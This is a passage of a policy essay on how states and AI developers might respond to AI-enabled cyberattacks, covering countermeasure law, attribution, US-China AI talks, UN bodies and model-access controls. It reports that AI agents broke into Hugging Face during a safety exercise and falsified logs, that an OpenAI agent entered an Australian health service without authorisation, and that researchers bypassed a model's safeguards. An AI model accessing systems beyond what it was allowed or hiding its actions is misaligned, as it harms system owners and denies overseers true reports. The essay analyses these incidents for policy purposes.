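| New Zealand, 2020 | Open to it in limited circumstances | Not addressed |
| Canada, 2022 | Not established in law | Not addressed |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Poland, 2022 | Not addressed | Permitted |
| Denmark, 2023 | Unclear | Favourable, but considers the law unsettled |
| Ireland, 2023 | Permitted in limited circumstances | Permitted in limited circumstances |
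| Costa Rica, 2023 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Austria, 2024 | Not addressed | Permitted |
| Colombia, 2025 | Not addressed | Permitted |

Estonia began the debate in May 2019, when President Kersti Kaljulaid told a conference in Tallinn that states not directly injured should be able to support a victim with countermeasures. France rejected the idea a few months later. Delerue thinks the two positions were closer than they seemed, because Kaljulaid was asking for the law to change and France was describing the law as it stood. In 2021, however, Estonia wrote as if the right already existed.

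A rule of customary international law requires both a general practice among states and a belief that the law permits or demands it. Canada's objection is that it did not find enough evidence of either. That is hard to dispute for cyber operations, since no state has publicly justified one as a countermeasure, even on its own behalf. The states in the table are also a narrow sample. Nine are Western or Eastern European states or their close partners, two are Latin American, and none is African or Asian.

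New Zealand updated three areas of its statement in June 2025, including collective countermeasures, according to MFAT's *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025). South Korea argued the same year that countermeasures may be necessary because anonymity puts victims of cyber operations at a structural disadvantage, but its argument covers responses by the victim, not by an ally. Belgium published a position in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026, and Estonia plans to revise its own. For now, an ally that hacked the host on the small country's behalf would be relying on a right that several governments support and France denies.

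### Protecting weak states without licensing strong ones

The main argument for collective countermeasures is that a right to respond is of little use to a country that cannot exercise it. In 2007, attackers flooded Estonian government, bank and media websites with traffic for three weeks. In 2022, ransomware disabled customs controls and payroll systems in Costa Rica, as Chatham House recounts. Supporters add that the victim of an armed attack may ask its allies to fight for it, so it seems odd that the victim of a less serious act may not ask them for a milder response.

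Deterrence theory suggests a further reason to let allies respond. If only the victim may respond, attackers do best to target states that lack the means to. Allowing allies to respond would raise the expected penalty for anyone who attacked a weak state, including attackers whom no government had yet named.

The main objection to collective countermeasures is that states could abuse them. Crawford associated countermeasures, especially collective ones, with "a history of power politics and gunboat diplomacy". Powerful states are best able to use them, and a small country that depends on a powerful ally may find it hard to refuse when the ally suggests that it ask for help. A group of stronger neighbours can also readily call its actions countermeasures, as Saudi Arabia and three other states did in 2017 when they blockaded Qatar over its alleged support for terrorism.

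Allied responses could also escalate the dispute. Five allies' responses might each be proportionate but excessive in combination, and if all five allies relied on the same mistaken report, the host could lawfully respond to each of them. Requiring a public request from the victim, and judging the allies' measures together against a single limit, would reduce these risks, although a public request would not show whether the victim had asked freely.

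Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) observe that the objectors include technologically advanced states such as France and Canada. However, capability only roughly predicts a government's position. Britain is at least as capable, and it has suggested that states consider how the law could accommodate a victim's call for help.

### The duty to stop harm from one's own territory

The small country may be able to hold the host responsible without proving that the host ordered anything. Under the principle of due diligence, a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to harm another state. The classic case began in 1946, when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning.

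In the hospital case, the small country would send the host's government the company's name, the server addresses and evidence of the damage, so the host could no longer claim ignorance. If the host had the means to intervene and did nothing, its inaction would be the breach, and the small country could take countermeasures to make it act. These would probably have to be milder than if the host had ordered the attack, because proportionality also depends on how serious the breach is.

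This duty is fairer than Clarke and Knake's proposal to blame governments for every attack launched from their territory. A host state that promptly investigates and shuts the company down has met its obligation, even if the hospitals have already been harmed. The duty also applies to whichever country the attackers use, so it suits a policy covering all actors better than a list of countries that are often suspected.

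The legal status of the due diligence duty is uncertain. All UN members have accepted a norm against knowingly allowing such use of their territory, but CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* describes that commitment as politically binding, which is weaker than a legal duty. ComplexDiscovery reports that most NATO allies consider due diligence legally binding in cyberspace, while the United States and Britain do not. It is also unclear what the duty would require of a country whose data centres only ran the model the company used.

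### Proposals for attributing AI-initiated operations

CSIS considers an independent international body for attribution unrealistic because officials in many countries regard the decision as their own. It suggests 12 questions for a government to ask instead. Several concern technical evidence and reports from allies. But the first is which state seems likely, from its public conduct, to violate the victim's sovereignty, and another is whether earlier incidents point to a particular state. These two questions are sensible, but a government that gave them too much weight would keep blaming familiar adversaries.

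Malik and colleagues propose a framework for operations that an AI system carries out without human approval of each step. The framework separates three findings: which state's system acted, which unit or commander deployed it, and whether the responsible commander knew or should have known what kind of acts it would commit. They would also require governments to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising certain offensive systems.

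The paper's most useful legal point is that a state remains responsible for its own forces when they use autonomous systems. If a military cyber command deploys an AI agent, Article 4 applies even when the software, rather than a soldier, chooses the next step. The second finding is less practical as a condition for responding, because it requires a documented record of the deployment. No such record was public in any of the three cases the paper examines: Stuxnet, the NotPetya malware of 2017 and the Volt Typhoon intrusions into American infrastructure. Article 4 does not require one, and a victim that waited for it would be unable to respond to states that keep their deployments secret.

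The framework is less useful when the attacker is a company. Suppose the host had hired the company to spy on the small country's ministries, and the company's AI agent locked the hospitals' records on its own initiative. Under Article 8, the small country would have to show that the host's instructions or control covered the hospital attack, and a contract for espionage might not prove that. The small country could also argue that the host breached its duty of due diligence if the host learned what the agent was doing and let it continue.

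## Talks between two powers and agreements among many

A victim state can negotiate an end to the misuse with the government it suspects, without first proving a breach of international law. That government may agree to restrain its hackers without admitting that it sent them. The best-documented example is the understanding on commercial espionage that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Washington on 25 September 2015.

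In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property to give its own companies a commercial advantage. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and open a hotline for disputes over those requests.

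The promise did not cover other espionage, so Chinese hackers could still steal fighter-jet plans for China's air force, and American agencies could still read Chinese officials' email. To show a breach, the United States would have to establish who had stolen a file and why.

### Whether the 2015 promise worked

The United States had pressured China before the announcement. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American nuclear, metals and solar companies. In April 2015 Obama created the US cyber sanctions regime, and shortly before Xi's visit American newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. China sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate, and the United States did not impose the sanctions.

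FireEye, an American security company, examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), it counted 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. The monthly count fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But according to FireEye, the overall decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their promise.

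The agreement therefore cannot have started the decline. The indictments fit the timing better, but so do changes inside China, where Xi was fighting corruption and tightening his control over the army. FireEye pointed to Chinese reforms, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure, but did not estimate how much each had contributed. It could count only the break-ins it detected, so some of the decline may have come from hackers learning to hide better. The agreement may have helped keep the numbers low for a time, which is less than its supporters sometimes claim.

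Accusations of cheating began almost immediately. In October 2015 CrowdStrike, another security company, reported Chinese attempts to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies, the first a day after the agreement was announced. By November 2018 a senior National Security Agency official was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with stealing business secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. The Los Angeles Times reports that the US government now believes its Obama-era cybersecurity agreements with China put American companies at a disadvantage.

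FireEye's figures cannot show whether China's restraint led other states to hold back, because FireEye counted only groups linked to China. To test that, a researcher would need similar figures for Russia, Iran and North Korea over the same months.

The promise spread to other countries. Britain obtained a similar one from Xi in October 2015, and the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, adopted nearly the same wording in November. When Britain joined the American accusations in December 2018, it said China had broken both commitments. Britain could cite the G20 commitment, but the G20 had provided no procedure for deciding whether China had violated it.

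A similar promise would do little about distillation. In 2015 the two presidents promised only that their governments would not steal or knowingly support theft. When the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models in April 2026, it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing those actors, as the Los Angeles Times notes. A private developer could copy a model without its government breaking such a promise, unless officials knowingly helped.

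### The AI talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

At a summit in Woodside, California, in 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI. Their delegations met in Geneva the following year. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought Beijing tended to regard any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

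Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan valued this mainly as evidence that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, American officials were exploring an emergency channel for discussing AI.

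The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue under the current US administration in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Linking AI to trade gives each side more to offer, but a dispute over chips can then delay work on safety.

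Xi's state visit later that month ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). Instead, each government published its own account of what it had accepted, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two accounts include a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They differ on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by November 2026" and Beijing promised in November.

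In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next exchange to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention these topics. A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report or what either should do after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

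Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement. volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that both countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems.

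Even if both leaders meant what Bessent described, a general could comply by approving a whole campaign and letting software decide each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. Trump also announced that he and Xi would develop "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

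The Shenzhen summit was separate from the working-level exchange due that month. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as upcoming and suggested that it next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. It is unclear whether they met that day, and neither side is known to have announced any results.

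The chip dispute was meanwhile getting worse. On 1 December the Chinese Commerce Ministry condemned US limits on remote access to computing power and sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Warning of accidents and stopping misuse

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident channel might have to deal with both accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments have very different reasons for reporting an accident than for reporting an attack.

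In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. If similar agents had entered a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese investigators would have found an intrusion from American servers and signs of a cover-up, the same evidence they would expect from an American intelligence operation. A prompt warning from Washington, with records from the developer, could have prevented China from retaliating for an attack that nobody had ordered.

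Such warnings benefit both governments but need a good deal of preparation. Paul Triolo told VOA that each country would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents to their government. The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. Triolo suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country might be enough. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm.

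Whether a government would report deliberate misuse depends on who is responsible. It will not report an attack it ordered, but it might report a criminal gang that is attacking foreign hospitals from its territory, especially if it fears that the victim will blame it. The channel could therefore help against criminals whom neither government protects, but it is less likely to help against intelligence agencies or against companies that officials want to support.

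A government could also abuse the channel by describing a deliberate intrusion as the work of an escaped agent. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, worries that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Timing and evidence would help distinguish an accident from an attack. A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim notices anything, rather than after the victim complains, and if it comes with logs that match the victim's own.

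Distillation fits neither category well. It is deliberate, but it doesn't break the victim's systems, and the two governments disagree about whether it is wrong. Chinese officials would have no reason to report a technique they consider normal. Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He was treating competition as the solution to misuse on the same day he announced an understanding with Xi on military AI.

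### What the multilateral bodies can do

Several international bodies deal with parts of the problem, but none can punish a state that misuses a model or order a developer to stop supplying an attacker.

| Body | Who takes part | What it can do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving as individuals | Assess published evidence on risks and benefits each year | The General Assembly appointed members in early 2026 |
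| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, along with companies and researchers | Discuss policy and share experience | The General Assembly set meetings for July 2026 in Geneva and 2027 in New York |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | States that ratify it | Oblige members to outlaw hacking and help each other obtain evidence | Open for signature since October 2025; needs 40 ratifications |
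| UN Global Mechanism on state conduct in cyberspace | All UN members | Develop voluntary norms and contacts by consensus | Began work in 2026 |
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China | Develop shared methods for testing models | Active since November 2024 |

Relying on reports by a few American developers gives an uneven picture of misuse. The scientific panel could help to correct this by comparing evidence from several countries and judging how common different kinds of misuse are. But it has no investigators and cannot demand a company's records. Its mandate, like the Global Dialogue's, also excludes military uses, so a hacking campaign by an army unit would fall largely outside its work.

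The cybercrime convention is the only one of the five that would create binding duties directly relevant to misuse. If a criminal group used an AI agent to lock a hospital's records, a member country would have to treat the break-in as a crime whatever tool the group had used. Police in the victim's country could ask another member to preserve server logs before the group deleted them, which could help identify the attackers and lead to arrests.

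However, the treaty deals with people and companies rather than states. A government can refuse to help if it believes helping would harm its security or other essential interests, and a government that employs the hackers would probably refuse on those grounds. Human rights groups object that authoritarian governments could use the same procedures to gather evidence against critics abroad. National ratification usually takes years, so victims of the 2026 attacks could not rely on the treaty.

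The Global Mechanism continues a series of UN negotiations on how states should behave in cyberspace. Those negotiations produced the norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for attacks. They also led to a directory, launched in 2024, through which officials from more than 100 countries can contact each other about a cyber incident. The directory is like a simpler version of the US-China channel, and a small country can use it without a special relationship with either power. But any state, including one accused of an attack, can block a substantive decision in the Global Mechanism.

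The institutes have more technical expertise. They test whether users can get around a model's safeguards and compare their methods, which can make misuse harder for everyone. In December 2025 they renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network can inspect a developer only with the developer's consent or under national law. China is not a member, which also limits the network's access to Chinese developers, although any institute can download and test a Chinese open-weight model.

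The two main AI powers disagree about how much authority such bodies should have. The United States opposed the appointment of the UN panel's members. At the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later he promoted guardrails that he and Xi would design themselves, so he seems to object more to limits that other countries help write than to limits in general.

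China has been more supportive of the UN. In a joint statement with the Netherlands, it endorsed a UN role in governing military AI, according to Elbalad News' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. China risks little by supporting a UN role as long as decisions require consensus, so its support is weak evidence that it would accept an investigation of its own hackers.

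### Choosing between the two forms

The two forms differ in ways that matter for misuse:

| | Agreement between two powers | Agreement among many states |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Four months from exploring a channel to announcing one in 2026 | Almost three years of formal negotiation for the cybercrime convention |
| Secret evidence | Few officials need to see it, but they work for a rival | Allies can share it in small groups, but rarely with the whole UN |
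| Enforcement | Either side can retaliate or walk away | Members can act on the agreed rule, but a body that needs consensus cannot |
| Third actors | Outside the agreement | Covered if they join |
| Legitimacy | Depends on whether others accept the two powers' authority | Stronger, though states that stay out may still object |

The United States and China announced their channel quickly, but they had not yet settled how it would work. UN negotiators had to agree on detailed legal text with nearly every country in the world. Comparing the speed of the two processes would be fairer after Washington and Beijing had chosen a reporting threshold and used the channel at least once.

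The strongest argument for a bilateral agreement is that most of the companies able to build frontier models are American or Chinese. If both governments restrained their own hackers and made their developers report incidents, they would deal with much of the problem without waiting for nearly 200 countries to agree. They could also discuss a particular intrusion in private, so that neither had to give in publicly. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but he considers dialogue useful for understanding the risks. Sisson likewise expected no breakthrough in November, but argued that later agreements could build on even a modest one.

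Bilateral talks also have sceptics in Washington. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubts Chinese claims to have little interest in human-level AI and to be unaware of its risks. He wants the administration to base its expectations of any talks on American interests. According to the Los Angeles Times, the talks could follow a familiar pattern in which Beijing claims to be behind and wins concessions. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a race with a single winner. The September announcement shows that the administration was willing to talk, though it may still see AI that way.

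A bilateral agreement may also depend too much on the people who made it. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump has about two years left in office. The Biden administration's dialogue on AI did not survive the last change of president, which gives Beijing reason to doubt that a new agreement would survive the next.

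Advocates' strongest argument for wider agreements is that bilateral talks exclude some of the victims. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have required anyone to warn Australia. It also would not cover a reseller in Singapore, a French developer or a group in Iran that runs an open-weight model.

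Wider agreements can also make national action look less arbitrary. If the United States punished a Chinese company for breaking an American rule, Beijing could call the punishment an attempt to hold China back. That would be harder to argue if China had accepted the same rule along with 100 other states. But the rule would have to be specific enough for states to tell when a company had broken it. A general promise to keep AI under human control would not help anyone decide whether a distillation campaign deserved sanctions.

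The experience of 2015 suggests that governments can combine bilateral talks with multilateral agreements. Two powers agreed on one narrow prohibition, and the G20 adopted it within two months. The two powers could settle the difficult wording first, and others could then join and report breaches of their own. But the G20 adopted the promise without a shared way to check compliance, and Britain's appeal to that promise three years later did not settle the dispute. A better sequence for AI would extend the incident channel's procedures to other countries along with the promise, so that Australia could receive the same warnings as China.

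### How a bilateral deal affects everyone else

Baliga and colleagues theorize that when one attacker is under suspicion, others can attack with less risk of being blamed. A bilateral deal can therefore affect countries that never signed it. The effect depends on whether the deal changes the partner's conduct or only the victim's willingness to blame the partner.

Suppose that, in the earlier worked example, the victim makes a deal with A but not with B. The figures below are again illustrative.

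| What the deal changes | A's attack rate | B's attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 32% |
| A halves its attacks, and officials know it | 16% | 25% |
| Officials stop punishing A, which attacks at every opportunity | 100% | 46% |
| Officials believe that A has halved its attacks, but it cheats | 40% | 25% |

If A really cuts its attacks, B has fewer attacks to hide its own among, so it cuts back somewhat too, even though nobody has negotiated with it. This is the best theoretical argument for concentrating on one partner.

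If the deal merely protects A from punishment, both attack more. A deal can have this effect without mentioning immunity. Officials might stop pursuing cases against A for fear of spoiling the next summit, as American officials did when they held back listings of Chinese companies in 2026.

In the last case, officials trust A too much. B still attacks less, but only because officials wrongly suspect it of A's attacks. The victim retaliates against B after about 40 per cent of A's attacks, up from 32 per cent before the deal. If B can respond, the agreement with A could start a conflict with B. The victim can reduce this risk by investigating A as carefully as before and believing its promise only as far as the evidence supports it.

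A third state that disliked cooperation between Washington and Beijing might also want the deal to fail. It could benefit from a single intrusion that looked Chinese if this led the United States to walk out of the talks, even though an attacker normally gains little by imitating a country that has become less aggressive. A working channel would give China a chance to answer the accusation with evidence before the United States walked out. The United States would still need its own investigators to decide whether to believe the answer.

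## Measures that apply to every actor

A government that targets a list of named actors has to decide whom to include, and habit, diplomacy or a faulty report can distort that decision. It can instead announce a penalty for a particular act, whoever commits it. Developers can apply the same access checks to all their customers, and potential victims can prepare so that attackers gain less. These measures differ greatly in how much attribution they need. A government must identify the culprit to impose a penalty, while a developer needs only some knowledge of the customer to check access, and potential victims can patch their software without identifying anyone.

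### A sample response rule

With a response rule, a government decides in advance which acts count, how sure it must be about the culprit and what it will do. This invented example covers only attacks on essential services:

*Anyone who deliberately uses an AI model to disrupt a hospital, power grid or water supply will face the response below, whatever their nationality and whoever employs them.*

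| Confidence about the culprit | Response |
|---|---|
| At least 90 per cent, with two independent kinds of evidence | Within 60 days, the government freezes the culprit's assets and bars companies from selling it AI services or chips for at least two years |
| 60 to 90 per cent | No penalty. The government asks the country where the attack originated to preserve evidence and investigate within 30 days |
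| Below 60 per cent | The government names no suspect, warns other possible victims and helps them fix the weakness |

*Each year the government will publish the number of cases in each row and explain any departure from the rule.*

The government punishes an actor only when it has strong evidence, in line with the earlier result on committing to a policy in advance. These penalties usually count as retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts, so the government does not have to lift them as soon as the attack ends.

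In a clear case, a gang locks a hospital's patient records. The AI developer's logs contain the gang's instructions, investigators trace payments to two of its members, and the hospital's network records match the logs. Investigators are 95 per cent sure that the gang is responsible, so the government freezes its assets. The government would do the same to a gang in Belgium or Brazil, and gangs in both countries can tell this from the published rule.

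Suppose an attack came through servers in China and the attacker ran an open-weight model, so no developer has any logs. Investigators estimate a 70 per cent chance that a Chinese group was responsible and a 20 per cent chance that an Iranian group was. The government punishes neither group and asks Beijing to preserve the servers' records. The 70 per cent estimate already takes into account how often Chinese groups have attacked before, so officials who treat that history as a further reason to act would be counting it twice.

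Requiring 90 per cent confidence before penalising a suspect would leave some attackers unpunished. Suppose there are 100 attacks, and investigators are 95 per cent sure of the culprit in half of them and 70 per cent sure in the other half. If a government acts only on the stronger half, it punishes the right culprit about 47 times and the wrong one two or three times. Acting on the other half too would add 35 correct penalties and 15 mistaken ones. Attackers would also learn to keep investigators' confidence below 90 per cent, for instance by avoiding commercial models. A government could reasonably choose a lower threshold, as long as it used the same one for every suspect.

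The most politically difficult case involves an ally. Suppose a company in a friendly country disables a foreign competitor's hospitals, and investigators are 95 per cent sure of it. Officials may prefer to settle the matter quietly because the ally shares intelligence with them. Under the sample rule they could still do so, but they would have to disclose and defend the exception. A government that expects to make many such exceptions would do better to write a narrower rule.

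The OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's health statistics service shows a gap in the sample rule's wording. An Australian government review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Under the sample rule, Australia would have imposed no penalty, because the agent disrupted nothing and nobody had intended the intrusion. But the word "deliberately" would have protected OpenAI even if the agent had shut down a hospital, and real attackers could also claim that their attacks were accidents. The rule would therefore need to be paired with a duty for developers to report such accidents promptly and pay for the damage.

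### How much to announce

Some security experts want the United States to declare a similar policy. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society, who placed a national AI deterrence strategy among the ten most important priorities. The strategy would cover the theft or sabotage of American AI systems by foreign states, but not an AI-assisted attack on a hospital. The paper argues that without a declared policy, the United States may miss the chance to deter an incident and then risk escalation by retaliating afterward.

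Gekker and colleagues recommend a detailed, largely classified policy for officials and a short, deliberately less specific public statement, rather than "a rigid public mapping of actions to consequences". This would leave room for unforeseen cases and for disputes over who was responsible. They also worry that publicly designating AI systems as strategic assets could advertise both their value and their weaknesses.

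Under a fixed public rule, Washington would also lose the leverage it gets from optional sanctions, which matters especially in dealings with China. But actors who have not yet been accused learn little from a secret policy, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it equally to friends and rivals.

A government could publish the acts it will penalize, the standard of evidence and a minimum penalty, while keeping its intelligence sources and harsher options secret. It could then negotiate any penalty above the minimum. A modest penalty that it always imposes may also deter more than a severe one that it often postpones.

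### Access by identity and purpose

Developers can prevent some misuse by setting restrictions before anyone has misused a model. Anderljung and Hazell distinguish between usage restrictions, which stop everyone from using a model for certain purposes, and user restrictions, which limit what particular people can do with it. Cybersecurity needs both, because a defender testing a hospital's network may make the same request as someone planning to break into it.

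OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access, introduced in May. In one example, a user asks for working code to exploit a published flaw in a common web tool:

- An ordinary user of GPT-5.5 gets a refusal, or an offer of safer help such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions.
- A verified defender gets the code and can use it to test whether a repair works, but cannot get the model to run it against a live website.
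- A smaller group with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber can also test live systems, provided they have permission to do so.

OpenAI still blocks requests to steal passwords or deploy malware, even from verified defenders. Since June it has required individuals with the most permissive access to protect their accounts against phishing. A criminal who took over one of these accounts would gain the defender's privileges.

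Anthropic first gave a powerful model, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations in April, under a programme called Project Glasswing. When it expanded the programme, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. On 6 October it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, and Glasswing members are to move into one called Specialized Access, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic also asks some users for a government-issued identity document, which an outside company checks.

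Such checks burden legitimate users, which Anderljung and Hazell call the trade-off between reducing misuse and reducing use. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people ask a model for help with a risky security task and 100 of them are attackers. A filter that blocks 99 per cent of the attackers and 5 per cent of everyone else stops 99 attackers, but also about 5,000 legitimate users. If a verification scheme then clears nine in ten of those users, about 500 remain locked out. If it also wrongly clears five attackers, six get through, including the one the filter missed. When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly block legitimate users, so a good appeals process is very valuable.

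Those left out will often be people who struggle to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is closed to free-plan users, which could exclude a student or a volunteer who maintains widely used software. Each company also sets its own standards for trusting and suspending users, so an attacker rejected by one can try another. A shared standard would make this harder, but if one company mistakenly rejected a legitimate user, others could then reject them too.

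### Bans by nationality and ownership

Other restrictions depend on where a customer comes from. By September 2025 Anthropic already refused to serve companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes. Some of those companies got around this through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban to any organisation controlled by companies from unsupported regions, including any organisation more than 50 per cent owned by them, directly or indirectly. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services wherever they operate, and that subsidiaries could use Claude to distil their own models.

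Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms was the first of its kind from a major American AI company and could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). The revenue estimate gives some idea of how much ordinary business the ban may have stopped. A medical software company in Singapore with a Chinese majority owner would lose access even if it had never misused AI. Determined developers still gained access, for example through the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported five months later.

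In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone on 12 June. It restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations after the government's approval on 26 June, and restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

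If Anthropic had been able to check passports, the order would have kept out a security engineer at a German hospital but let in an American criminal. The table compares the order with the other methods.

| What decides access | Legitimate users who lose access | Misusers who can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity and purpose | Defenders who lack documents, a paid plan or a known employer | People with a clean record, or with someone else's account |
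| Past conduct on the account | Customers whose stolen access keys an attacker has used | Banned users who open new accounts |
| Ownership of the company | Harmless businesses with Chinese owners | Developers who buy access through resellers |
| Nationality | Foreign defenders and researchers | Domestic criminals, and foreigners with false papers |

Knowing who owns a customer can still be useful, particularly for distillation, where the concern is which company ends up with the copied abilities. For break-ins, it is a poor substitute for knowing what the customer is doing. A developer could check some customers more closely because of who owns them, but ban only those who misuse the model or refuse the checks.

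### A general standard applied to one company

The June order also shows how a government can apply a general concern selectively. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, a rule based on this capability would have covered several developers, but the order named only Anthropic's models. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

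Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it still trained a new filter in response. The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

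That month, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Case-by-case approval formally applies to everyone, but it lets officials favour some customers, and a foreign hospital is unlikely to be among the first approved.

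Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have started drafting a common scale for rating techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It would measure how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A government could announce a score above which it will act, whichever company built the model. It should have independent experts set the score, because the results would affect the companies drafting the scale.

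### What access rules cannot reach

None of these checks applies to open-weight models, and filters inside the software offer little protection. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

A state that stole a closed model's parameters could run it without passing any identity check, so access rules can keep such a state out only if the developer also prevents theft. Security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five levels in a framework by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, considers this well below what is necessary against a state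 as capable as China.

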